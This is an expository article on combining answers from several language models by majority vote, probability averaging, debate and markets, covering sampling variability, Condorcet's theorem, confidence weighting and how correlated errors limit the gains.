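# Combining Answers from Several Language Models by Voting, Debate and Markets

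## What it means to combine several models' answers

A language model, a computer program that produces text, can give a wrong answer to a question. One remedy is to put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and combine the replies into one answer. There are three main ways to do this. In a vote, the most common answer wins; a similar method averages the probabilities that the models give. In a debate, each model receives the others' answers and may revise its own. In a market, the models bet on the answer, and the amounts staked or the resulting price determine the combined answer.

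In voting, debate and markets, an agent is a language model, or one run of a model, that gives its own answer to the shared question. Five runs of one model therefore count as five agents. Each method's aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the agents' answers into one group answer.

### Why one model gives different answers

A model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. This is called sampling, and a setting named temperature controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets it out, is:

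P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a model has only two tokens to choose from, Yes and No, and Yes scores one unit higher, it draws Yes 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. In a long reply, each token also affects the ones after it, so an early difference can lead to a different conclusion.

At temperature 0 a model always takes the most likely token, so in theory it should repeat itself exactly, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines (2025) sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of a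 batch affects the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. With software that stopped batch size from affecting the scores, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Some models change their final answers much more often than others. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question of a multiple-choice test ten times and called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. Llama-3-8B, a small model, was consistent on 53% of questions at temperature 0.3 and on only 11% at temperature 1. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stayed between 94% and 98%. The small model's overall score hardly changed between runs, even though many of its individual answers did, so a stable score doesn't show that a model answers each question consistently.

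Reasoning before answering also makes a model's answers more consistent. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 yes/no questions about the order of people in a line, each in two equivalent wordings. The two answers matched in 79% of pairs without reasoning and 99% at high reasoning effort, although agreement dropped to 67% in a separate test with the longest lines. Answers to open-ended questions tend to vary more. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments, and about three quarters of the themes in one run had no counterpart in another.

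### Why ask more than once, and why ask more than one model

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over many independently sampled answers from that model is almost always right. This method is called self-consistency. Voting can help only when the answers differ, which they often do. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), sixteen runs of a model all gave the same answer on only 457 of 1,000 questions.

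Asking a model the same question repeatedly, however, does not correct a mistake that it makes nearly every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models answered each of 93 items on legal documents twelve times. When all twelve of a model's answers to an item agreed, they were correct in 80% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Further sampling under the same conditions would probably not expose the remaining errors.

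The main argument for asking different models is that they may have learned from different data, so one may know what another has wrong. The benefit is smaller than the number of companies selling models might suggest, and mistakes that the models share limit every method of combining their answers. On the measure of excess agreement in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 against a second call to itself and 0.203 against Claude Opus 5, a model from a rival laboratory.

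### The four steps

Every method can be broken down into the same four steps, one of them optional:

1. Answer: each agent replies to the question, with or without a stated probability.
2. Exchange (optional): agents see something of what the others answered and may change their own answer.
3. Weight: the procedure decides how much each agent's answer counts.
4. Select: the aggregation rule produces the group answer.

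| Method | Answer | Exchange | Weight | Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote or average | Each agent answers alone | None | Equal, or by accuracy or confidence | Most votes, or the average probability |
| Debate | Each agent gives a first answer | One or more rounds of reading and revising | Usually equal | Often a vote on the last answers |
| Market | Each agent forms a probability | Through the price, if agents can see it | The amount each agent stakes | The outcome that the stakes or the price favour |

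The exchange step in a debate is simple. In the experiments of *Debate or Vote* (2025), each agent received a prompt containing the other agents' latest responses and its own, with instructions to use these opinions "as additional advice" and to state a final answer in a fixed format. A program could then read and count the answers. The procedure that *CortexDebate* (2025) calls Multi-LLM Debate also ends in a majority vote over the last round.

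One drawback of debate is that its rounds must run one after another, whereas independent samples can run in parallel. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) lists two others, the extra computation and the danger that agents drift to a wrong consensus under social pressure.

A simple weighting gives each agent one vote. If each model's accuracy is known, the weights can reflect it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives more weight to more accurate models and zero weight to a model that does no better than guessing. In a market, each agent sets its own weight by choosing how much to stake. Unlike votes and debates, markets also need a resolution, the step that settles which answer was right so that winners can collect.

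In published work on debate, the select step varies more than the other steps. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 papers. Of the 97 procedures with a formal decision rule, 46% used a majority vote, 21% continued until the agents agreed, 5% used a weighted vote and 4% used an average. About four in five debates in the survey ran on copies of a single model.

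### Two kinds of debate

The word "debate" is used for two different arrangements. In a debate among peers, agents start from their own answers, may revise them, and together produce the group answer. In a debate staged for a judge, two agents argue for assigned positions, and a third party decides who is right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied staged debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 received opposite statements about a scientific or technical development, one true and one false. Each copy defended its statement over three short turns, and then a person or a weaker model chose between the statements. Staged debate is meant to help a judge supervise systems that know more than the judge does.

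Voting cannot settle a staged debate, because by design one agent argues each side. An agent's position also does not show what it would have answered alone. A staged debate succeeds if the judge decides better after hearing the arguments than before, whereas a debate among peers succeeds if the group's final answer is right.

To tell the two apart, it is more useful to check whether the agents chose their positions, and whether the procedure is meant to produce an answer or to inform someone else's decision, than to check for a judge. A judge agent made the final decision in 39% of the approaches that Motger and colleagues surveyed, in some cases after agents had argued for their own answers.

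### One question, five agents

A small example shows how much depends on the aggregation rule. The question is yes/no, and the true answer is Yes. Five agents state these probabilities for Yes:

| Agent | Probability of Yes | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 0.45 | No |
| D | 0.45 | No |
| E | 0.40 | No |

A majority vote gives No, by 3 to 2, but averaging the probabilities from the same five answers gives 0.56, which means Yes.

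The vote depends only on which side of 0.5 each agent is on, while the average also depends on how far each agent is from 0.5. A and B are above 0.5 by a total of 0.50, and C, D and E are below it by a total of only 0.20. The majority is therefore below 0.5, by three votes to two, but the average is above it.

This example doesn't show that averaging is better than voting, since the vote would have been right if the truth had been No. The average also depends heavily on A. If the other four keep their figures, it gives Yes only when A states more than 0.60, so the result depends on whether A has good grounds for 0.90 or is overconfident. Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right.

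An exchange step could move the group toward either answer. If C and D move to 0.55 in response to A's reasons, the vote becomes 4 to 1 for Yes. If A drops to 0.45 in response to the majority, the vote becomes 4 to 1 for No and the average falls to 0.47, so both rules give the wrong answer. In a market, the outcome would depend on A's budget and how much of it A staked.

### How researchers report a gain

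Because one question cannot show which method is better, researchers run each method on hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers and compare the share it gets right. They usually state the difference in percentage points. A rise from 70% to 77% is a gain of 7 percentage points, or a relative increase of 10%, and it is not always clear which of the two a paper reports.

A gain also needs a baseline, the simpler method against which it is measured. Three are common:

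- a single answer from one model;
- the best single model in the group;
- a majority vote at equal budget, meaning that the vote may use as many model calls or tokens as the method under test.

In a hypothetical debate, three agents answer each question and then revise their answers twice, which makes nine model calls per question. The debate reaches 80% accuracy.

| Baseline | Accuracy of the baseline | Apparent gain from debate |
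|---|---|---|
| One answer from one model | 70% | 10 points |
| The best single model | 76% | 4 points |
| A vote over nine independent answers | 80% | 0 points |

All three comparisons are correct, but a paper that included only the first would report a large success. The third shows that reading and revising gave no improvement over a vote among nine separate answers. If the third comparison matches only the number of calls, it still favors debate, because prompts that contain other agents' answers use more tokens.

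Baselines are a practical problem in this literature. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, rarely found papers that compared one multi-agent system with another; many used only a single agent as the baseline. Tillmann also noted that many studies leave out standard errors. These matter when gains are small, since a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points on 1,000 questions and 4 points on 100. Motger and colleagues add that papers seldom report accuracy together with token use. They also note that a debate involves roughly a dozen design choices, many of them unstated, so two results for "debate" may come from rather different procedures.

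### The test sets that recur

Five sets of questions appear again and again in these comparisons:

- TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot.
- MMLU, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
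- GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics problems in words, each with a number as its answer.
- CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.
- ETHICS tests whether a model can predict widespread moral intuitions about everyday situations.

The benchmarks measure different things, so a gain on one may not carry over to another. An arithmetic mistake on GSM8K may well differ from run to run, in which case a vote can correct it. TruthfulQA tests for false beliefs that models can pick up from human writing, and several models may have picked up the same one, so a vote may not correct it. On ETHICS, a "correct" answer is one that agrees with common moral judgment, which is a looser standard than getting the arithmetic right.

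Most of these tests have short, fixed answers, which suit all three methods because a program can count identical options, average their probabilities or pay out on them. With free text, someone must first decide which replies mean the same thing. The answer keys are also imperfect. Two outside reviewers of TruthfulQA disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of this came from the reviewers' own mistakes. All five sets date from 2021 or earlier, and the strongest current models make few errors on the easier ones, so combining their answers can correct little there.

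## Voting and averaging

A program takes a majority vote by extracting the final answer from each agent's reply, such as the number after "The answer is", and returning the most common one. It breaks ties at random or by a fixed rule.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, a vote over repeated samples from one model, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed the model several worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering, then sampled 40 replies to each question and counted only the final answers. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers.

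Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need everyday knowledge. The baseline was a single reply at temperature 0, so voting used forty times as many replies. Voting cannot produce an answer that no sample contains. On puzzles that require joining the last letters of four words, the much smaller UL2-20B scored 0% with and without voting.

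Voting helps only when the answers differ, so a temperature of 0 is a poor choice. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 in groups of one, three and five agents. With three or more agents, a temperature of 0.5 gave better majority decisions than 0. In the paper's model, each agent has its own piece of evidence. If every agent always picks the likelier side, weak and strong evidence lead to the same vote, but with some randomness, the strength of the evidence affects the count. The paper also proves that when agents are random enough, no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss than a majority vote.

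### Condorcet's theorem

The main argument for voting comes from a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, which Karge (2026) restates in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*. If independent, equally accurate agents choose between two options, and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as more agents vote.

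With five agents, a correct majority means that three, four or five of them are right. If each is right 60% of the time, the probability is:

P = 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote is therefore right 68.3% of the time, 8.3 percentage points more than one agent. Eleven agents reach 75% and 101 reach about 98%. By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, five agents have a correct majority only 31.7% of the time, and 101 agents about 2%.

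Real models often make the same mistakes, so these figures are too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Even when samples are independent, the theorem applies to the chance of a right answer on one question, not to a model's average over a test. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote of five raises its accuracy to 94.2% on the first half and lowers it to 31.7% on the second. The new average is 63.0%, a gain of 3 points, compared with 8 if the model were right 60% of the time on every question.

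*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting greatly improved accuracy on some questions. The questions were very hard for both models. A stronger model's most common answer would probably be wrong on fewer questions, so voting would lower its accuracy on fewer of them.

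Voting can also help a model that checks other models' work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models decide whether long research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements. Repeated votes by the same model improved its decisions, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model made consistently.

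### More than two options

With several options, the right answer can win a vote even if most agents choose something else. It only has to be the likeliest single answer. Choi, Zhu and Li proved this in *Debate or Vote* for independent agents with the same beliefs. Let N be the number of agents, K the number of options, and Δ the margin, meaning the probability of the right answer minus that of the runner-up. If N is greater than K/Δ², then:

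P(correct vote) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

The condition on N requires many agents. If an agent choosing among four options has a 40% chance of picking the right one and a 20% chance of picking each of the others, the margin is 0.2 and K/Δ² is 4/0.04, or 100. The formula then gives no guarantee for a panel of five, and at 200 agents it guarantees only 16%. A direct calculation, with ties broken at random, shows that five such agents choose the right answer 51% of the time, compared with 40% for one agent.

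Choi, Zhu and Li give another lower bound on the chance that the majority is right. If each of N agents is right with probability p above one half, the bound is 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five agents at 60%, it is 9.5%, while the true chance is 68.3%. Both bounds show that voting becomes reliable as the panel grows, but neither helps much in judging a small panel.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a tighter lower bound, 1 − (K − 1)exp(−NΔ²/2), on the probability that the vote returns the model's most likely answer. In the four-option example, the bound first exceeds zero at 55 agents and reaches about 95% at 200. It applies even when the most likely answer is wrong, in which case a large vote is very likely to return the mistake.

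### Averaging probabilities

The average in the earlier five-agent example, 0.56 for Yes, is an arithmetic average, or linear pool.

The geometric average, or logarithmic pool, multiplies the probabilities and takes the nth root, where n is the number of agents. For the same five agents, the two options come to:

- Yes: (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.40)^(1/5) = 0.535
- No: (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.60)^(1/5) = 0.373

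The two results do not add up to 1, so the last step divides each by their sum. The pooled probability of Yes is 0.535/0.908, or about 0.59.

Both averages favor Yes, but the geometric one is more sensitive to agents that are nearly certain. If agent A moved from 0.90 to 0.99, the arithmetic average would rise only to 0.58, while the geometric average would rise to 0.70. A single agent that states a probability of exactly 0 makes the geometric average 0, whatever the others state, so the geometric average is riskier when agents are overconfident.

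Neither average can be more extreme than the most extreme agent's probability, so both are too cautious if the agents have separate evidence. If the agents start from even odds and their five pieces of evidence are fully independent, the correct method is to multiply their odds. This gives 9 × 1.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.67, or about 6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. The right figure for real agents depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which their stated probabilities do not show.

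### Weights based on accuracy

The accuracy-based weights in *Beyond Majority Voting* are the best possible ones for agents that err independently. With K options, an agent with accuracy x gets the weight:

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

When there are two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One of the more accurate agents can outvote five of the less accurate ones, but not six.

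This formula uses past accuracy instead of stated confidence, so it requires good estimates of accuracy but not calibrated agents. When no answer key was available, the researchers estimated accuracy from how often the models agreed with one another over many questions. On MMLU, four models scored 89.3% with a plain vote and 90.4% with these weights, while the best of the four scored 91.0% alone. On UltraFeedback, where the task is to predict which of two replies is preferable, the weighted vote scored 73.7%, the plain vote 72.2% and the best model 73.1%. The weighted vote is thus most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

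### Weights based on confidence, and abstention

Weights can also vary from one reply to the next. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) asked the model after each reply whether it was correct (1) or incorrect (0). They used the probability the model assigned to "1" as the confidence score, rescaled the scores to serve as weights, and chose the answer with the largest total weight.

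Across nine models and four test sets, ten weighted replies were on average as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, which is 46% fewer replies for the same accuracy. With five weighted replies, the reduction was 41%. When the number of replies was equal, weighting improved accuracy much less, by a relative 1.1% with ten replies and 1.6% with five. From a baseline of 70%, that is about one percentage point.

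A confidence measure improves on plain voting when it tends to score right answers above wrong answers to the same question, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. The best-calibrated of the four measures, in which the model wrote 0 or 1, saved the least, 10% with ten replies. To explain why, Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and gives exactly these figures as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but all its replies to a given question carry the same weight, so the weighted vote is the same as a plain one. The most useful measure ranked pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

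Not every model has such a signal:

- In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, the same type of confidence score was slightly worse than chance at separating right from wrong answers by Qwen3-1.7B.
- Bahuguna used the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen option and the next best one. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gap helped to tell right from wrong answers across the whole test, but not among answers to the same question.
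- Wang and colleagues weighted replies by the probability that PaLM-540B gave to their text, and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the 74.4% of the plain vote.

Anyone using confidence weights should first test the confidence measure on the same model and the same kind of questions they plan to use it for.

Abstention is the extreme case, in which an unsure agent gets no vote. In Karge's model, agents first practice on tasks with known answers and keep a running estimate of their own accuracy. An agent votes only if its confidence that its accuracy is above one half meets a set threshold. For example, an agent that starts with no view of its accuracy and then gets three tasks right and two wrong is about 65% confident that its accuracy is above one half. It votes if the threshold is 50% and abstains if the threshold is 75%.

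If three agents have 70% accuracy and two have 40%, the majority is correct 65.5% of the time. This rises to 78.4% if the two weak agents abstain. Karge supports the method with a proof and simulations, but reports no accuracy gain for actual language models. The method depends on practice tasks that resemble the final one. It removes generally weak agents, but does not stop a strong agent from voting on a question it is likely to get wrong.

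### Delegated votes

An unsure agent can pass its vote to others instead of abstaining. Sakai, Song and Larson tested this in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* with 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B, divided into 16 groups of eight. Each group supports its most common answer. A group keeps its whole vote if all eight samples agree. Otherwise, it keeps part and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. A program measures the similarity by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Groups that receive votes may pass on a share of them, until every vote has reached an answer.

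On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% with a plain vote to 42.2%. Among the 8,099 questions without a near-unanimous answer, it corrected the plain vote 366 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 185 times. All of the gain came from letting divided groups delegate their votes. Giving extra weight to recipients that seemed better did not help.

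Delegation does not require agents to state their confidence, but it works only if agreement within a group is a sign of accuracy, which is not always the case. In Bahuguna's experiment, Llama-3-8B was right only 28.6% of the time on the questions where its samples agreed most, less often than on those where they agreed least. The result for delegation comes from one very small model at a high temperature, so it would be unwise to expect the same gain elsewhere.

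### Surprisingly popular answers

A majority can be wrong when a mistake is widespread. Prelec and colleagues proposed a remedy for human crowds in 2017. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more common than predicted. If 60% answer Yes but people predicted on average that 75% would, No is "surprisingly popular" and wins. The idea is that people who know the truth often also know the common mistake, while those who make the mistake expect most others to agree with them.

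In an early application to language models, Goel (2023) adapted the idea to the replies of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was up to 24 points higher than with standard methods. TruthfulQA focuses on common misconceptions, which suits the rule particularly well.

For groups of models, *Beyond Majority Voting* reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers calculated predictions from the models' answers to other questions instead of asking the models for them. They proved that, if agents err independently, the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than a plain vote does. In a simulation with two options and four agents of 60% to 90% accuracy, the rule was right 79.9% of the time and the plain vote was right 85.1% of the time.

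They therefore reversed the rule. With two options, the reversed version in effect adds the predicted support for an answer instead of subtracting it. An answer gains if it comes from models that usually agree with the rest. This version scored 90.5% in the simulation and 90.0% on MMLU, 0.7 points above the plain vote. It needs only a large set of questions that the same models have answered, not calibrated confidence. But it can strengthen a shared mistake, because models that often make the same errors also agree often.

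### When the answers are free text

A program cannot simply count free-text answers. Common solutions are to group the answers or have a model write a new one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a less common solution, peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other agents' answers.

Grouping by meaning puts two replies together if a second model judges them equivalent or if their embeddings are close. The largest group wins. The result depends on the threshold for treating replies as the same, since a strict threshold splits the votes for a correct answer across several groups and a loose one groups it with errors.

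Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to decide which of three models' answers to trust, using embeddings and grouping as inputs. It scored 8.1 points above a majority vote and 4.6 above the best single model. The program needed about 3,200 questions with known answers for training and validation. The test questions also had fixed answers, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles open-ended questions. Another reason for caution is that Kallem describes taking 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817.

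An alternative to voting is to have a model read all the replies and write one answer. Mixture-of-Agents (2024) does this in layers. Several models answer, the models in the next layer read those answers and write new ones, and a final model combines the last set. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this with Self-MoA, which takes all its answers from the strongest model. Self-MoA did better in many of their tests, because adding weaker models lowered the average quality of the answers the final model had to combine. Mixing models is therefore worthwhile only if the added variety makes up for the weaker answers. Both methods depend on the final model's judgment, so a reader can't check the result by recounting votes.

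### How often a panel looks divided

A person who sees the individual votes may take disagreement as a sign that something went wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often it should occur among independent agents of equal accuracy. They define visible dissent as at least two votes on each side of a yes/no question. For N agents with accuracy p, where q = 1 − p, its probability is:

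P(dissent) = 1 − q^(N−1)(Np + q) − p^(N−1)(Nq + p)

As a panel grows, a correct majority and visible dissent both become nearly certain, but dissent does so faster when each agent's accuracy, p, is below 80%. Each added agent multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq), where q = 1 − p, and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel by roughly p. These factors are equal at p = 0.8. At p = 0.7 they are 0.92 and 0.70, so the chance of near-unanimity falls much faster than the chance of a wrong majority.

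When each agent is 60% accurate, a visible split first becomes more likely than a correct majority with six agents (72.6% against 68.3%). This takes 14 agents at 70% accuracy and 32 at 75%. Above 80%, a visible split is never more likely than a correct majority, but it is still common. Twenty agents with 90% accuracy have a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time and are visibly split about 61% of the time.

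A split vote can therefore still be right, but it is less reliable when the margin is small. If 14 agents are each 70% accurate and make independent mistakes, their vote is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it splits 8 to 6. Under these assumptions, reliability depends only on the margin, so an 8-to-6 vote is as reliable as two agents that agree. Five agents that all agree would be right 98.6% of the time.

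## Why shared mistakes limit every group

The 98.6% figure for five agents that all agree holds only if they make mistakes independently, and language models don't. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would be right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

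### Measuring error correlation

Error correlation is the degree to which agents are wrong on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). To calculate it for two agents, score every answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then take the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. If both agents have the error rate ε and their error correlation is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is:

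P(both wrong) = ε² + ρε(1 − ε)

If two agents each get 30% of questions wrong, they are both wrong on 9% of questions when the correlation between their errors is 0, on 23.7% when it is 0.7, and on 30% when it is 1.

Samples from one model can be independent on each question and still have highly correlated errors across a test, because they all tend to be wrong on questions that are hard for the model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both effects in small models that made rough numerical estimates. The samples' errors were almost uncorrelated when measured from the model's average answer to the same question in the same run, but their correlation was typically about 0.9 when measured from the true answer.

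### The effective number of agents

The effective number of agents is the number of fully independent agents that would be as informative as the actual group. It follows from the variance of an average. Suppose that each of N agents has errors with variance σ², and that every pair has the correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors then contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

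Var(average) = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For n independent agents, the variance would be σ²/n. The two are equal when:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents at a correlation of 0.7 therefore count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent agents. A hundred would count as 1.42, and the count stays below 1/ρ, or 1.43 here, however many agents are added. Even a weak correlation sets a low limit. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand agents at a correlation of 0.1, which count as about ten.

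*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) applied the formula to seven models that answered multiple-choice questions, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) applied it to three trading signals from language models. The table lists their results alongside those for the nine judges and the numerical estimates.

| Source | Group | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
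| Nee and colleagues | 7 models | 0.285 | 2.58 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different models | 0.591 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 trading signals | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

A majority vote of the three trading signals was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one signal alone. If the signals had been independent, the vote would have been right 64.9% of the time.

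### What the formula leaves out

The effective number describes how much an average varies, and a vote can do better or worse than it suggests. On yes/no questions, *Odds Law* shows, a very large majority is wrong only where each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. Two hypothetical groups with the same average accuracy and the same error correlation can therefore have different limits:

| Accuracy of each agent | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy of a very large vote |
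|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on half of the questions, 60% on the rest | 70% | 0.048 | Close to 100% |
| 73.3% on nine tenths of the questions, 40% on the rest | 70% | 0.048 | Close to 90% |

In the first group, some questions are just harder, so the vote needs more agents. In the second, a tenth of the questions mislead most agents, and more votes make the wrong answer more certain on those questions.

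Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. No vote among the models could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy.

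When a question has more than two options, the result of a vote also depends on which wrong answers the agents give. Suppose three of five agents are wrong. The right answer wins with two votes if they give three different wrong answers, but loses 3 to 2 if they all give the same one. The error correlation is the same in both cases because it depends only on whether each agent was wrong.

### How often models make the same mistake

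Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

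More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face. Sharing a developer added 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, and sharing an architecture added another 7.6 on Hugging Face. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, since good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

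Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Likely causes of shared mistakes among language models include overlapping training data and preference training, which adjusts models toward answers that people rate highly.

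Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. Independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one case in which all nine were wrong. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%, while a simulation of independent models with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. Differences in how difficult the pairs were, judged by how much people disagreed about each one, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's score and the simulation's. On two similar test sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared mistakes may have been defensible readings.

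Shared mistakes also help explain why the 15-model vote on Colombian law (84.3%) trailed the best single model (90.5%). When models got one of the 305 multiple-choice questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal accuracy also held the vote back. The models averaged 74.6%, well below the vote, and the weakest scored 57.7%.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper treats this as a sign that the group has the knowledge but voting can't recover it. The figure is weak evidence for that, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

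Knowing the correct answers to similar questions can help a vote slightly outperform the best model. In the test by Nee and colleagues, a plain vote scored 88.6%, while the best of seven models scored 95.3%. Weighting each model by its accuracy on other questions raised the vote's score to 96.2%, 0.9 points above the best model.

### Learning which models err differently

Weights can also reflect how correlated the models' errors are. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 254 yes/no events from a prediction market. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On 94 questions that were still open when the last model's training data ended, the plain average of the models' probabilities scored 0.313. A logistic regression, a formula with a weight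 for each model, fitted to 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241.

The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors were least correlated with the others'. Weight had a rank correlation of 0.482 with independence and −0.075 with individual accuracy. Nine models had negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the group's estimate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with only 15 models a correlation of 0.482 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The baseline was also poor, since a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

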